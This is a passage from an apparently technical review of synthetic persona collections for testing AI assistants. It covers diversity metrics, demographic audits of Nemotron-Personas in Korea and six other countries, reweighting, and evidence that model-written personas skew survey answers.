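The KL divergence is 0.71 for collection 2. It is infinite for the collection without type C because *q*₃ = 0. People often avoid the infinity by giving each empty type a tiny share, but the result then depends on the size of that share. The divergence is about 0.04 if type C gets a share of one in 1,000 and about 0.18 if it gets one in a million. If *p* and *q* are swapped, the collection without type C has a divergence of only 0.02, so a report that gives "the KL divergence" without the direction leaves out essential information.

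Both measures treat all types as equally different. The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart they are. It is the smallest average distance people must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose types A, B and C are people aged 30, 50 and 80. Replacing the 80-year-olds with 50-year-olds gives a distance of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 years, and replacing them with 30-year-olds gives 0.02 × 50 = 1 year, although the total variation distance is 0.02 in both cases. This works well for ages and incomes, but for occupations somebody has to choose the distances, such as the one between a nurse and a plumber. Leaving out a rare type still adds little to the distance.

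*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes a related measure, the Fréchet Inception distance, which researchers developed for images and later applied to text. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each set and computes the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The fit captures only the embeddings' averages and spreads, so a population split into two hostile camps can get the same score as one in which most people are moderate.

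Any of these distances can be zero for each attribute separately even when the combinations are badly wrong, as *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) argues. For example, half of a country's adults might be women, and 40% of its adults, all of them men, might have done military service. A program that draws sex and service independently would get both shares right, but half of its veterans would be women. The total variation distance would be 0 for sex, 0 for service and 0.40 for the two together.

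The collection also has to be compared with the right reference. Song and Hong obtained different distances for the same Korean personas depending on which month's official statistics they used and whether those statistics included foreign residents. Many attributes may have no official statistics.

### Repetition in text

If a collection has no reference population, a tester can at least check whether the profiles repeat each other. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares the usual scores:

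- **Compression ratio:** the size of all the texts joined together, divided by their size after a program such as gzip has compressed them. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity.
- **N-gram diversity:** the number of different *n*-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) divided by the number of all *n*-grams, added up for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The maximum is 4.
- **Self-repetition:** for each text, log(*N* + 1), where *N* counts how often its four-word runs turn up in other texts. The score is the average over all texts.
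- **Homogenization score:** the similarity of two texts, averaged over all pairs. The similarity can be the longest sequence of words that they share, or a comparison of embeddings called BERTScore.

Joined into one text, the invented profiles "a nurse who likes tea" and "a nurse who likes jazz" have 10 words, 9 two-word runs, 8 three-word runs and 7 four-word runs. At each length, 6 of these are different. The *n*-gram diversity is the sum of the four fractions, 6/10 + 6/9 + 6/8 + 6/7 ≈ 2.9.

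These scores take little compute and are good at exposing templates, but they are very sensitive to length. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a set of whole news articles had an *n*-gram diversity of 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles had 3.04. Comparing Persona Hub's single sentences with DeepPersona's long narratives would therefore mean little unless one first cut them to equal length. BERTScore, by contrast, hardly varies between sets of text. It was 0.683 for summaries written by people and 0.684 for summaries written by GPT-4.

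A deeper problem is that the wording of persona descriptions can vary independently of the people they describe. A thousand differently worded descriptions of the same lonely widower would do well on all four scores, while descriptions of a thousand very different people in one fixed sentence pattern would do badly. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, applied such scores to prompts written with Persona Hub's personas, and they acknowledge that measuring content diversity is still an open question.

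Researchers still often use word counts as evidence that test users are diverse. *UserToolBench* (2026) reports that the two most similar of its ten user profiles share about 23% of their vocabulary, but correctly notes that this does not make the ten representative of a population. *PersonaEval* (2026) is less cautious. It plots its profiles by word frequency and concludes from the spread that each application is tested by "a diverse set of users". The plot shows that the profiles are not copies of one another, but it does not measure how the simulated users behave.

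### Similarity of embeddings

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for a text's meaning, should catch the thousand descriptions of one widower. The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance. With *d*ᵢⱼ = 1 − the cosine similarity of personas *i* and *j*,

mean pairwise distance = the sum of *d*ᵢⱼ over all pairs / the number of pairs.

This measure is easy to understand but levels off quickly as the number of types grows. In a large collection with *k* equally common and completely unrelated types, it is about 1 − 1/*k*, so going from 10 types to 100 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.99.

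Friedman and Dieng proposed the Vendi score to avoid this. Their method fills a table *K* with the similarities of all *n* personas to one another, divides it by *n*, and computes the eigenvalues *λ*₁, …, *λ*ₙ of the result. These are *n* numbers that are never negative and add up to 1, so one can treat them like the shares of *n* separate types. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−(*λ*₁ ln *λ*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ ln *λ*ₙ)).

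For two personas with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The score is 2 if they have nothing in common, about 1.75 if *s* = 0.5, and 1 if they are identical. More generally, as *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains, a sample with a score of *v* is as diverse as *v* completely dissimilar items.

The Vendi score generalises the effective number from the three-type example. It gives the same 1.5 and 3.0 if people of the same type have a similarity of 1 and people of different types have a similarity of 0. If types B and C instead have a similarity of 0.8, the effective number for collection 2 is still 3.0, but the Vendi score falls to about 2.4. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents accounting for similarity as the main advance over the effective numbers used in ecology, which treat two species of beetle as no more alike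 than a beetle and a whale.

Su and colleagues tested such measures on texts whose correct order by diversity was known. They assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one respect, such as the number of topics, and checked whether each measure ordered the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did much worse on these sentences than on artificial data, and the researchers advise against using it. The best single measure was graph entropy, which measures how evenly each text's distances to the other texts are spread, followed by the Vendi score. The study tested only single sentences, so this ranking of the measures may not hold for profiles of several pages.

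The distance between two persona descriptions in an embedding model reflects differences in writing style as well as differences between the people described, and the model doesn't separate the two. Suppose a collection contains three profiles: a 70-year-old widower who always follows his doctor's advice, a 70-year-old widower who always ignores it, and the first man again, but in a rambling first-person monologue. The two men are opposites for a test of health advice, but their descriptions share almost every word, so many embedding models will probably place them closer together than the two versions of the first man.

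How much style affects a Vendi score depends on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With embeddings trained on meaning, the two sets had similar Vendi scores, 89.0 and 83.8. With embeddings trained on style, the human essays scored 3.3 and the model essays 1.57. Neither pair of scores is the true diversity of the essays, so a Vendi score means little unless the embedding model is also named. For the same reason, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares Vendi scores only when they come from the same embedding model.

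A profile that contradicts itself or drifts off the subject may raise the diversity score because it resembles no other profile. Paglieri and colleagues name style and incoherence as reasons why the diversity of free text is still so hard to measure. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score together with a separate measure of quality. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) combines diversity and quality by dividing the number of outputs that are both valid and different in meaning by the number of all outputs. To apply this to personas, somebody would have to decide which ones are valid, and a strict judge might reject the unusual people whom a stress test needs. People asked to rate diversity directly often confuse it with quality, according to *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025).

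### Geometry of questionnaire answers

Paglieri and colleagues mostly avoid free text. They have each persona answer a questionnaire on a five-point scale and average the answers for each trait, typically two or three traits per questionnaire. Every persona becomes a point in a space with one axis per trait, and diversity becomes a matter of how well the points fill that space. They use six measures. One is the mean pairwise distance again, this time between points, and another is the KL divergence from an evenly spread set of points. The other four are:

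- **Coverage:** the share of the space that lies within a fixed distance of at least one persona. A computer estimates it by scattering 10,000 random points and counting those with a persona nearby.
- **Convex hull volume:** the volume of the smallest shape without dents that contains all the personas. With two traits, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.
- **Largest empty region:** the radius of the largest ball that contains no persona.
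- **Minimum distance:** the distance between the two most similar personas.

A hypothetical example shows why one of these measures is not enough. Suppose the traits are trust in doctors and worry about health, each scored from 1 to 5. One collection has 25 personas, one for each pair of whole-number scores on the grid. The other also has 25, but they are all at the grid's four corners, with six or seven identical copies at each.

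| | Even grid | Four corners |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull area | 16 | 16 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Minimum distance | 1 | 0 |
| Radius of the largest empty region | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Coverage within a distance of 1 | 100% | 20% |

The collection in the corners has only four different people, all of them extreme, but its hull is as large as the grid's and its mean distance is larger. Its minimum distance is 0, which shows that it contains copies. However, the grid's minimum distance would also be 0 if a single persona appeared twice, and Paglieri and colleagues found this measure the noisiest of the six.

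Coverage comes closest to measuring what a stress test needs, but it depends on the radius counted as covered around each persona. Paglieri and colleagues choose the radius at which the same number of evenly spread points would cover 99% of the space. With more personas, this radius shrinks and high coverage is harder to reach. When they used the same generator to write 100 personas instead of 25, coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.59, although the convex hull nearly doubled. Coverage figures for collections of different sizes are not comparable.

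Su and colleagues found that convex hull volume performed worst of all their measures. They computed it after reducing 384-dimensional embeddings to two dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about questionnaires that have only two or three traits to begin with. But it is a reason for caution with studies such as *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), which computes the hull from reduced embeddings of personas' written responses. That study also uses the Vendi score and the mean pairwise distance.

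Questionnaire scores can overstate diversity because the program that writes the personas has the traits in advance and can write them straight into the profiles. Paglieri and colleagues published a profile of a former electrician called Elias that includes the sentence "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly human abilities. If Elias then has to say how threatening he finds AGI, his answer partly shows that the model can turn 0.91 into "strongly agree". So 25 personas could give widely varying answers and still be much the same in every other way.

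### Comparison with real respondents

The points can fill the whole space and still include combinations that no human being has. To find out, one needs answers from real people. The simplest comparison looks for exact matches, as in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025):

precision = personas whose combination of attributes occurs among the real people / all personas

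recall = real people whose combination occurs among the personas / all real people

*SemaPop* (2026) interprets low precision as a sign of impossible people, like the three-year-old surgeon, and low recall as a sign that real but rare combinations are missing. But recall can stay high even when a rare combination is missing. In the three-type example, a draw without any type C has a recall of 98%, because type C makes up only 2% of the real people. Counting types instead of people would give a recall of two thirds.

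Exact matching doesn't work for personality scores because hardly any two people have the same ones, so researchers use nearest neighbours instead. In a common version, they draw a ball around each real respondent that reaches as far as that person's *k*-th nearest real neighbour. A persona inside any of these balls counts as within human bounds. To measure how much of the human range the personas cover, researchers reverse the roles, drawing balls around the personas and counting the real people inside them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses this method for generated texts, with *k* = 3.

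Paglieri and colleagues made a nearest-neighbour comparison between 100 personas and 1,000 real people who had taken a Big Five personality test. They measured the share of personas that fell within human bounds and the share of the human range that the personas reached. In one baseline, personas that consisted of only a name all fell within human bounds because they all gave middling answers, but they reached only 28% of the human range. Conversely, a collection can reach much of the human range by scattering personas everywhere, including where no real people are. The two measures therefore have to be read together. Even a separate group of real people reached only 91% of the range, so 100% is not the right benchmark.

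Outliers can also distort these measures. A persona far from all the others gets a very large ball, which may include many real people it hardly resembles. Similarly, a few respondents who ticked boxes at random can widen the human bounds so much that almost any persona fits within them.

The real people are also just a sample. If one person in 1,000 has some rare combination of traits, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 includes nobody like that. A persona with this combination may then count as unrealistic, and a collection without one scores no lower, even though a tester looking for rare users would want such personas included.

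### Why neither a count nor a duplicate filter measures diversity

Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk (2026), in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, pooled about 40 million persona descriptions from four public sources, including Persona Hub and Nemotron-Personas, to get invented shoppers for a study of which brands chatbots recommend. Removing descriptions with nearly the same words left 4.2 million, and removing those with nearly the same meaning left about one million. A language model then assigned each persona an industry. Three of the 511 industry labels account for 60% of the personas. The entropy of the distribution across industries is 3.37 bits, so the effective number of industries is 2^3.37, or about ten.

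Removing near-duplicates does not guarantee that a collection is diverse. *PersonaHate* (2026), which derives personas from posts on the message board 4chan, uses the same limit on embedding similarity as Persona Hub, 0.9, which cut 305,616 hateful personas to 257,473. Such a filter guarantees only that any two remaining personas have a similarity below 0.9. If 1,000 personas all had a similarity of 0.89 to one another, the filter would keep every one of them, but their Vendi score would be about 3.

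The threshold's meaning also depends on the embedding model. A similarity of 0.9 can indicate a near-copy with one model and a loose resemblance with another, so two collections filtered at 0.9 may differ greatly in how repetitive they are.

### The choice of attributes

Any diversity measure can reflect only differences in the attributes it is given. In the three-type example, suppose half of the type A personas in collection 1 live alone, and we split type A by this attribute into two types, each making up 45% of the collection. The effective number of types rises from 1.5 to 2.7, although the personas haven't changed.

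How diverse a real collection appears can depend on which attribute is reported. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk divide the entropy of each attribute by its maximum, so that 1 means a perfectly even spread. Their million personas score 0.37 for industry, 0.58 for type of market and 0.73 for gender. Reporting only the gender score would be accurate, but it would make the collection look more diverse than the other two scores suggest.

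Including every available attribute does not solve the problem, because the score then depends on how many attributes there are of each kind. MatrAIx's schema has far more attributes for software tools than for emotions. If a similarity function weighted them all equally, two personas who differed only in whether they were in despair would count as almost identical. A tester concerned with despair has to measure it separately or give it far more than equal weight.

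## Do the collections match the demographics of real populations?

A tester can compare a collection with a country's official statistics on age, sex, region and a few other attributes, provided its personas have those attributes. Two studies from 2026 did this for the Korean version of Nemotron-Personas. The shares of each sex, age group and province were close to the official figures, but the shares of several combinations of attributes that include occupation were not. There is much less evidence for other collections.

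### Which collections can be checked

A typical Persona Hub entry gives a job or a hobby but no age, sex or country, so there is little to compare. No full demographic audit of the released personas appears to exist. The closest is a side test in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*. Joonhyung Bae, of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, searched a million of the expert personas for entries that clearly indicate both a sex and an occupation. Only 1,591 (0.16%) were usable, and they covered four occupations. Women's share of the teachers was 0.79 times the official United States figure, and their share of the software developers was 1.5 times the official figure. Bae treats this as a trial of the method, and it can hardly be more than that because the personas need not be American.

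A language model could guess the missing attributes. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulated surveys, uses a model to give each of 34,907 life stories a probability for every age group, sex and so on, but the developers warn that the totals are not estimates of a real population. Guesses from one-sentence personas would be worse, because the model would have to rely on assumptions such as nurses being women. In *Not All Personas Are Worth It* (2025), ChatGPT rated 500 Persona Hub personas 3.05 out of 5 for their fit with Korean culture, but that rating doesn't measure how many of them are old, female or rural.

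Collections with separate fields for age, sex and occupation are much easier to check, but they are not necessarily representative. The profiles in *PersonaFactory*, for instance, are younger and more educated than a representative population.

### How correct totals hide wrong combinations

Take an invented town of 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are over 70 and 200 are widowed. Most of the widowed are old. As with sex and military service in the earlier example, a program that draws age and marital status separately gets both totals right but the combinations wrong. Only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of its personas are both over 70 and widowed:

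| | Real town | Personas drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70, widowed | 150 | 40 |
| Over 70, not widowed | 50 | 160 |
| 70 or under, widowed | 50 | 160 |
| 70 or under, not widowed | 750 | 640 |
| **All over 70** | **200** | **200** |
| **All widowed** | **200** | **200** |

The total variation distance between the two columns is 0.22. Someone testing how a chatbot treats lonely old widowers would find only about a quarter as many in the collection as there should be. The collection also has 160 widowed people aged 70 or under, compared with 50 in the town.

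Researchers do build personas this way. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes simulated social media users whose attributes come "independently from real-world population distributions", although the program uses age and gender when it draws their politics. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) compared the gender and age of its Canadian and American personas with reference statistics, but only one attribute at a time. It rated the agreement high or excellent, but the personas in the table above would match perfectly on the same kind of check.

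One way to avoid the problem is to start from records of real individuals, in which the combinations of traits are already right. *PERSONA* (2024) used anonymised individual responses to the American Community Survey, a large census survey. It then used GPT-4 to remove about 8.5% of the resulting profiles as inconsistent, though some of those may only have been unusual.

### Occupation, study and military service in the Korean personas

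NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, the data sheet for the extended Korean version, describes the collection as highly representative, with an important exception: sex, income, education and field of study each affect a persona's occupation independently. An engineering degree can make a persona more likely to operate machinery, and so can being a man, but the program has no separate figure for women with engineering degrees.

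Bae used that admission to decide what to check in the standard Korean version, which has one million records of adults aged 19 to 99 and carries the same warning. The basic attributes matched well when checked one at a time. The shares of men and women were off by 0.06 percentage points, and the shares of the provinces were off by the same amount on average. The share of people with a bachelor's degree was further off, at 7.1 points too high.

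For combinations, Bae used Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two attributes go together:

*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × (*k* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of people, *k* is the number of categories in the attribute with fewer categories, and χ² adds up how far each cell of the table is from what independent draws would produce. *V* is 0 if one attribute carries no information about the other and 1 if the link is as strong as it can be. In the invented town it is 0.69 for the real people and 0 for the personas. Bae used a rule-of-thumb threshold, counting a combination as failing if *V* among the personas was less than 0.7 times its official value.

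| Combination | *V*, personas | *V*, official | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | Fails |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | Fails |
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | Fails, but depends on how job titles are sorted |
| Sex, age and being in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | Passes, with large errors in some age groups |
| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | Passes |
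| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | Passes |

**Field of study and occupation.** In a Korean survey of university graduates, 83% of those who had studied education worked in professional occupations, compared with 40% of the personas with that degree. For information technology, the figures were 65% and 26%. Among those who had studied engineering, 18% of real graduates and 4% of personas operated plant or machinery. The survey covered recent graduates, while the personas are of all ages. When Bae kept only personas aged 23 to 26 with a four-year degree, the gap for engineering stayed the same and the other two gaps grew.

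**Military service.** Korean men have to serve in the military, usually in their early twenties. Bae estimates that 26 to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on duty at any time. Only 1.1% of the male personas aged 19 to 25 are, compared with 1.7% of those aged 31 to 35. Even if no men aged 23 to 25 served, the share for ages 19 to 25 should be about 15%. A tester who wanted to see how a chatbot responds to a miserable conscript would find less than a tenth as many young conscripts as there should be.

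**Sex and occupation.** Occupations are less divided by sex among the personas than in Korea's real population. Women make up 39.5% of managers among the personas but 18.8% in the official statistics. For machine operators the figures are 29.3% and 9.7%, and for craft workers 24.9% and 11.1%. Women are underrepresented among clerical workers, at 40.9% instead of 52.8%. The verdict of "fails" is less solid than these figures because it depends on how the collection's 2,120 different job titles are sorted into official groups. Bae's automatic rules gave a ratio of 0.58. After Bae reviewed 757 titles by hand, the ratio was between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the threshold, though the excess of female managers and machine operators hardly changed.

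Cramér's V measures only the strength of a link, so a pass can also hide errors that leave the strength about the same. For example, the link between sex, age and labour force participation is about as strong as it should be, but 61% of male personas aged 19 to 29 are in the labour force, compared with 45% of real men that age. Among personas over 60, the share is about 13 points too low.

Names and marital status both passed, but Bae had included them as controls to check that the method could detect a good match. The names were expected to pass because NVIDIA took them from the Supreme Court statistics used as the reference.

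The independence assumptions that NVIDIA acknowledges do not fully explain the failures. A model in which sex and field of study affect occupation separately could still reproduce the full link between sex and occupation, and NVIDIA's list of assumptions does not include military service. Bae could not tell whether the statistical model, the settings of NVIDIA's software or the language model caused the failures, and NVIDIA has not published enough detail to settle the question.

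Together, these errors distort estimates about Koreans that are based on the personas. Bae trained a simple model on the personas to predict a person's type of occupation from sex, age and education. On personas left out of the training data, the predicted shares of each occupation type nearly matched the actual shares, with a total variation distance of 0.001. On 816 employed people from the Korean General Social Survey, the distance was 0.159.

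### The same test in six other countries

Bae then compared women's share of each occupation with official figures in the six other countries the collection covered at the time. An occupation counts as outside the band if women's share among the personas is less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the official share.

| Country | Groups outside the band | Largest difference in women's share, in percentage points |
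|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4 of 9 | +20.7 (managers) |
| United States | 5 of 10 | +46.5 (construction labourers) |
| India | 4 of 8 | +44.1 (service and sales) |
| Singapore | 4 of 7 | −29.3 (service and sales) |
| Japan | 2 of 7 industries | +14.6 (agriculture and forestry) |
| Brazil | 1 of 6 | +6.2 (construction trades) |
| France | 0 of 6 | −5.9 (artisans) |

The American figure means that about half of the construction labourer personas are women, when the real share is about 4%. The French result doesn't show that those personas are the best, because they have only eight different occupations and errors average out in broad groups. When Bae merged the Korean occupations into six groups, the number outside the band fell from four to two. The count also depends on the reference data. India has four groups outside the band when compared with a recent labour survey and seven when compared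 with the 2011 census, which is the source NVIDIA names.

Bae's Japanese result also covers only sex and industry. NVIDIA states in the data sheet for the extended Japanese version that occupation is independent of education once prefecture and sex are known. If so, among the personas, a woman in Osaka with a doctorate is no more likely to be a scientist than one who left school at 15.

### Why one collection has many distances

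Song and Hong examined the combination of sex, age group and province, for which NVIDIA reports no independence assumption. With two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces, the million Korean records fall into 204 cells. The total variation distance between the distribution of records across these cells and that of the register of residents for April 2026, the month of the collection's release, is 0.0181. The share of any group built from these cells therefore differs from its share in the register by at most 1.81 percentage points, which is about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people.

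Song and Hong calculated two other distances to show how small this one is. If the three attributes were drawn separately from the official totals, the distance would be 0.0520. Even if a perfect program drew a million people at random from the register, the distance would be about 0.0051. The distance for the Korean personas is much closer to the second figure.

The distance falls to 0.0056 when the same personas are compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals, which differs from the previous reference in two respects.

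First, the match depends on the date of the comparison, because the ages in the file are fixed while real people get older. Across 19 monthly editions of the register between 2023 and 2026, the distance between the collection and the register ranged from 0.0075 in January 2025 to 0.0222. People aged 70 or over make up 15.2% of the collection, the same share as in the January 2025 register but less than the 16.3% in the April 2026 register. A tester with only the newer register might have concluded that NVIDIA's program produces too few old people, when the real population had aged.

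The second is who counts as the population. The register lists nationals at their registered address, including those who live abroad. The census counts people where they live, and its figures can include or exclude the 1.9 million adult foreign residents. In late 2024, the distance was 0.0083 from the register, 0.0056 from the census without foreign residents and 0.0142 from the census with them. A year later, the register was the closest of the three, at 0.0125.

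The 0.56-point figure is thus the most favorable that Song and Hong calculated before the 2025 census came out, and they don't claim that NVIDIA used that census. They argue that the right reference depends on whom the personas should represent. A pollster needs to compare them with the electorate. For a chatbot that anybody in Korea can use, the census that includes foreigners is more suitable, though it only approximates the chatbot's actual users, who may well be younger than the country's population.

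### What reweighting can repair

Weighting, which corrected the failure rate in the eating-disorder example, can also correct a collection's demographics. The most thorough method gives every persona in a cell the weight

*w* = official share of the cell / share of the cell among the personas.

In the invented town, each widowed persona over 70 would count 150/40 = 3.75 times, and each widowed persona of 70 or under about 0.31 times. The combinations are then exactly right, but at a price. The precision of a weighted average corresponds to an effective number of personas,

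*n*ₑ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which here is about 680 out of 1,000. Everything the test finds out about old widowers still comes from 40 personas.

Official statistics often give only the totals for each attribute. In that case, raking, a standard method in survey research, adjusts the weights to match one total after another until all of them fit. In the invented town the totals already fit, so raking would leave every weight at 1.

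For the real Korean personas, Song and Hong found that raking to the April 2026 register reduced the distance from 0.0181 to 0.0073. Weighting by cell reduced it to zero and lost almost no precision, with all weights between 0.87 and 1.24. This was possible because none of the 204 cells was empty. Using single years of age gives 2,754 cells, 25 of which have no personas to weight. Bae similarly found too many men aged 99 in every province and no men of certain ages between 90 and 97.

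Weighting also corrects only the attributes that go into it. After Song and Hong's adjustment, the conscripts are still missing and there are still too many female machine operators. Adding occupation and education would help in principle, but the groups quickly become tiny. When Bae grouped the records by sex, age band, province, education and occupation, 89,215 were in groups of fewer than five. Song and Hong left marital status, education and occupation out of their study because they had no official counts of comparable quality for the combinations.

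### How often researchers say whom their personas represent

Researchers have to decide which population they mean before they can choose a reference. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas, published at leading AI conferences between 2023 and early 2025. Two researchers coded each study. Of the studies, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population", 8% particular occupations, and 5% patients or other healthcare groups. About half (30 studies) named no demographic attributes in the main text, and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

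The studies that named attributes most often named gender (25 studies), age (19) and race or ethnicity (17). Five mentioned disability and one mentioned veterans. A third of the studies reused an existing dataset such as PersonaChat unchanged, so they inherited whatever target population, if any, its makers had in mind.

These numbers make the field look slightly worse than it is. Batzner and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "persona", which also brought in work on film characters and on keeping a chatbot's personality consistent, neither of which needs census figures. For some of these counts they read only the main text, so they may have missed details in an appendix. Their search also ended before NVIDIA released the first Nemotron-Personas in June 2025, so the review cannot show whether collections with census data have improved matters. Still, most authors could have followed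 the review's first two recommendations, to define the task and then name the population, with no more than a sentence each.

### Correct shares do not make correct users

Suppose that a collection does match the right population in every cell. Let *p* be a group's real share and *q* its share among the personas, and let *r* and *s* be the rates at which an assistant fails the group's real and simulated members. Summed over all groups, the error in the measured failure rate is

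sum of (*q* − *p*) × *s* + sum of *p* × (*s* − *r*).

Good demographics or good weights remove the first sum. The second depends on whether the simulated members of a group behave like the real ones. For example, an assistant might fail 30% of real users over 70 but 10% of simulated ones, and 5% of everyone else, real or simulated. In the invented town, where 20% of people are over 70, the true failure rate would be 10%, but a test with perfect demographics would report 6%.

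In their audit, Song and Hong call demographic agreement "necessary but not sufficient" for valid responses. They cite research in which one or two of a persona's attributes dominated the language model's answers, whereas in real people the effects of several attributes accumulate. Bae's audit does not judge whether the personas are plausible as Koreans, and Bae recommends real surveys for finding out what Koreans think. Bae considers the same personas fine for stress-testing software and for sampling varied profiles, where nobody will read the results as facts about a population.

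## Do the collections cover the range of human opinions and personalities?

The collections mostly do not cover the full range. Personas' survey answers vary less than real people's, and letting a language model write more of the profile has rarely helped. Google DeepMind's persona generator covers more of the range, largely because a program, rather than the language model, sets each persona's position on a trait. Its personas still cover only about 63% of the range of real personality scores, compared with 91% for a separate group of real people.

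### When the model writes more of the persona

Most collections combine facts from statistics with details that a language model makes up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how the made-up part affects the personas' opinions. (This group, at Columbia University, is not the one behind MatrAIx.) They built personas in four tiers:

1. Meta personas have an age, a sex, a race and a home state. A program draws all four together from Census Bureau data, without a language model.
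2. Objective tabular personas have 16 more facts, such as income, education and health insurance. A language model fills these in, mostly from fixed lists.
3. Subjective tabular personas also have Big Five scores, quirks, a lifestyle, a religion and political views, which the model chooses too.
4. Descriptive personas are free prose. The model receives the four facts of a meta persona and makes up everything else.

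Six openly available models wrote 1,000 personas per state for each of the last three tiers, about a million in total. A language model then played each persona and answered multiple-choice questions, choosing exactly one option for each.

To compare the answers with those of real people, Li and colleagues used an alignment score:

alignment = 1 − *W*

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real answers. In a two-party election, it is the difference between a party's simulated and real vote shares. If 51% of a state's personas vote Democratic and 43% of its real voters did, the alignment is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, which is high even though the simulation predicts the wrong winner. If every state had an eight-point error toward the same party, the simulation would give that party all the close states.

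In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas. The meta personas came closest to the real result. The more of the profile the model wrote, the further the vote moved towards the Democrats, until they won every state. Donald Trump actually won 31 of the 50 states. The simulated votes for 2016 and 2020 shifted in the same direction, although the models had presumably seen those results in training.

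The drift also appeared when one model played personas that another had written. However, it does not always go in the same direction, since another model, Yi-34B, leaned clearly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

Li and colleagues also asked the personas about many subjects besides elections. They used 500 questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion surveys with real people's answers, and the differences between the tiers were much larger on some topics than on others. On 20 more questions that the researchers wrote themselves, personas with more model-written content were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheap polluting one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. No real people answered these 20 questions, so the results show which way the model's writing shifts the personas' answers but not how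 far it shifts them from real people's answers.

### Cheerful profiles

To look for an explanation, Li and colleagues ran the profiles through TextBlob, a simple program that rates how positive and how subjective a text is. The more the model had written, the higher both ratings were, and the descriptive personas were the most positive. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" stood out in the descriptive personas from Florida, while words for hardship and bad experiences were missing.

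They infer that language models avoid unflattering descriptions of people, and that happy, emotional profiles skew the answers, especially on social issues. The first inference fits the evidence well. The second is more speculative, because nobody rewrote the same profiles in a gloomier tone and asked the questions again. The election result also has a more direct explanation. The language model fills in the third tier's fields for ideology and political views, and if it writes "Liberal" and "Democrat" too often, the votes will skew Democratic however cheerful the rest of the profile is. Some of the emotion may also come from the request, which asked for a "vivid" persona who feels "real and three-dimensional".

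For safety tests, the lack of personas facing hardship is probably a bigger problem than the lack of Republican personas. Proud personas with loving families and strong communities will seldom tell a chatbot that they are in debt or have nobody to talk to.

### The same problem in newer models

Li and colleagues used six models from 2023 and 2024, so their results could be out of date. Three studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that the narrowness persists with newer models, although the effect of longer profiles is less clear.

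Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, took 640 profiles from the Korean version of Nemotron-Personas, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. They had GPT-6-sol play each profile and choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. They then removed parts of the profiles to see how each part affected the answers. The table gives the share choosing the first position on four of the questions, and the average gap over all eight.

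| Question | Full profile | Four demographic facts | No persona | Real Koreans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and family | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Housing | 98% | 97% | 49% | 53% |
| Climate technology | 12% | 76% | 100% | 51% |
| Environmental penalties or voluntary efforts | 43% | 38% | 18% | 54% |
| **Average gap from real Koreans** | **31 points** | **30 points** | **41 points** | |

Demographic facts brought the model's answers closer to those of real people, but adding a life story did not bring them closer still. The averages in the first two columns are similar even though the answers on individual topics changed a lot. On climate technology, the life stories turned a clear majority for one position into an even larger majority for the other. On housing, the model's answer without a persona was close to the real figure by accident, and adding a persona moved it 45 points away.

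A forced choice can exaggerate agreement. If every persona leans only slightly towards one position and the model always gives its most probable answer, the answers will be unanimous. In that case, adding randomness to the model's choices should restore much of the variety. When Jang and colleagues tried this, the average gap was still 31 points, so most of the leanings were not slight.

They also used the original questionnaire, which has more than two options. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked an identical pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people from the same group. The differences between groups of personas also did not match the real ones. In 110 comparisons where one group of real Koreans favoured a position more than another, the personas showed the same difference in 49 and the opposite difference in 51.

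Jang and colleagues also built personas from the records of 498 people who took part in a 2017 Korean poll on nuclear reactors. These personas did not reproduce the opinions that the participants held at the start.

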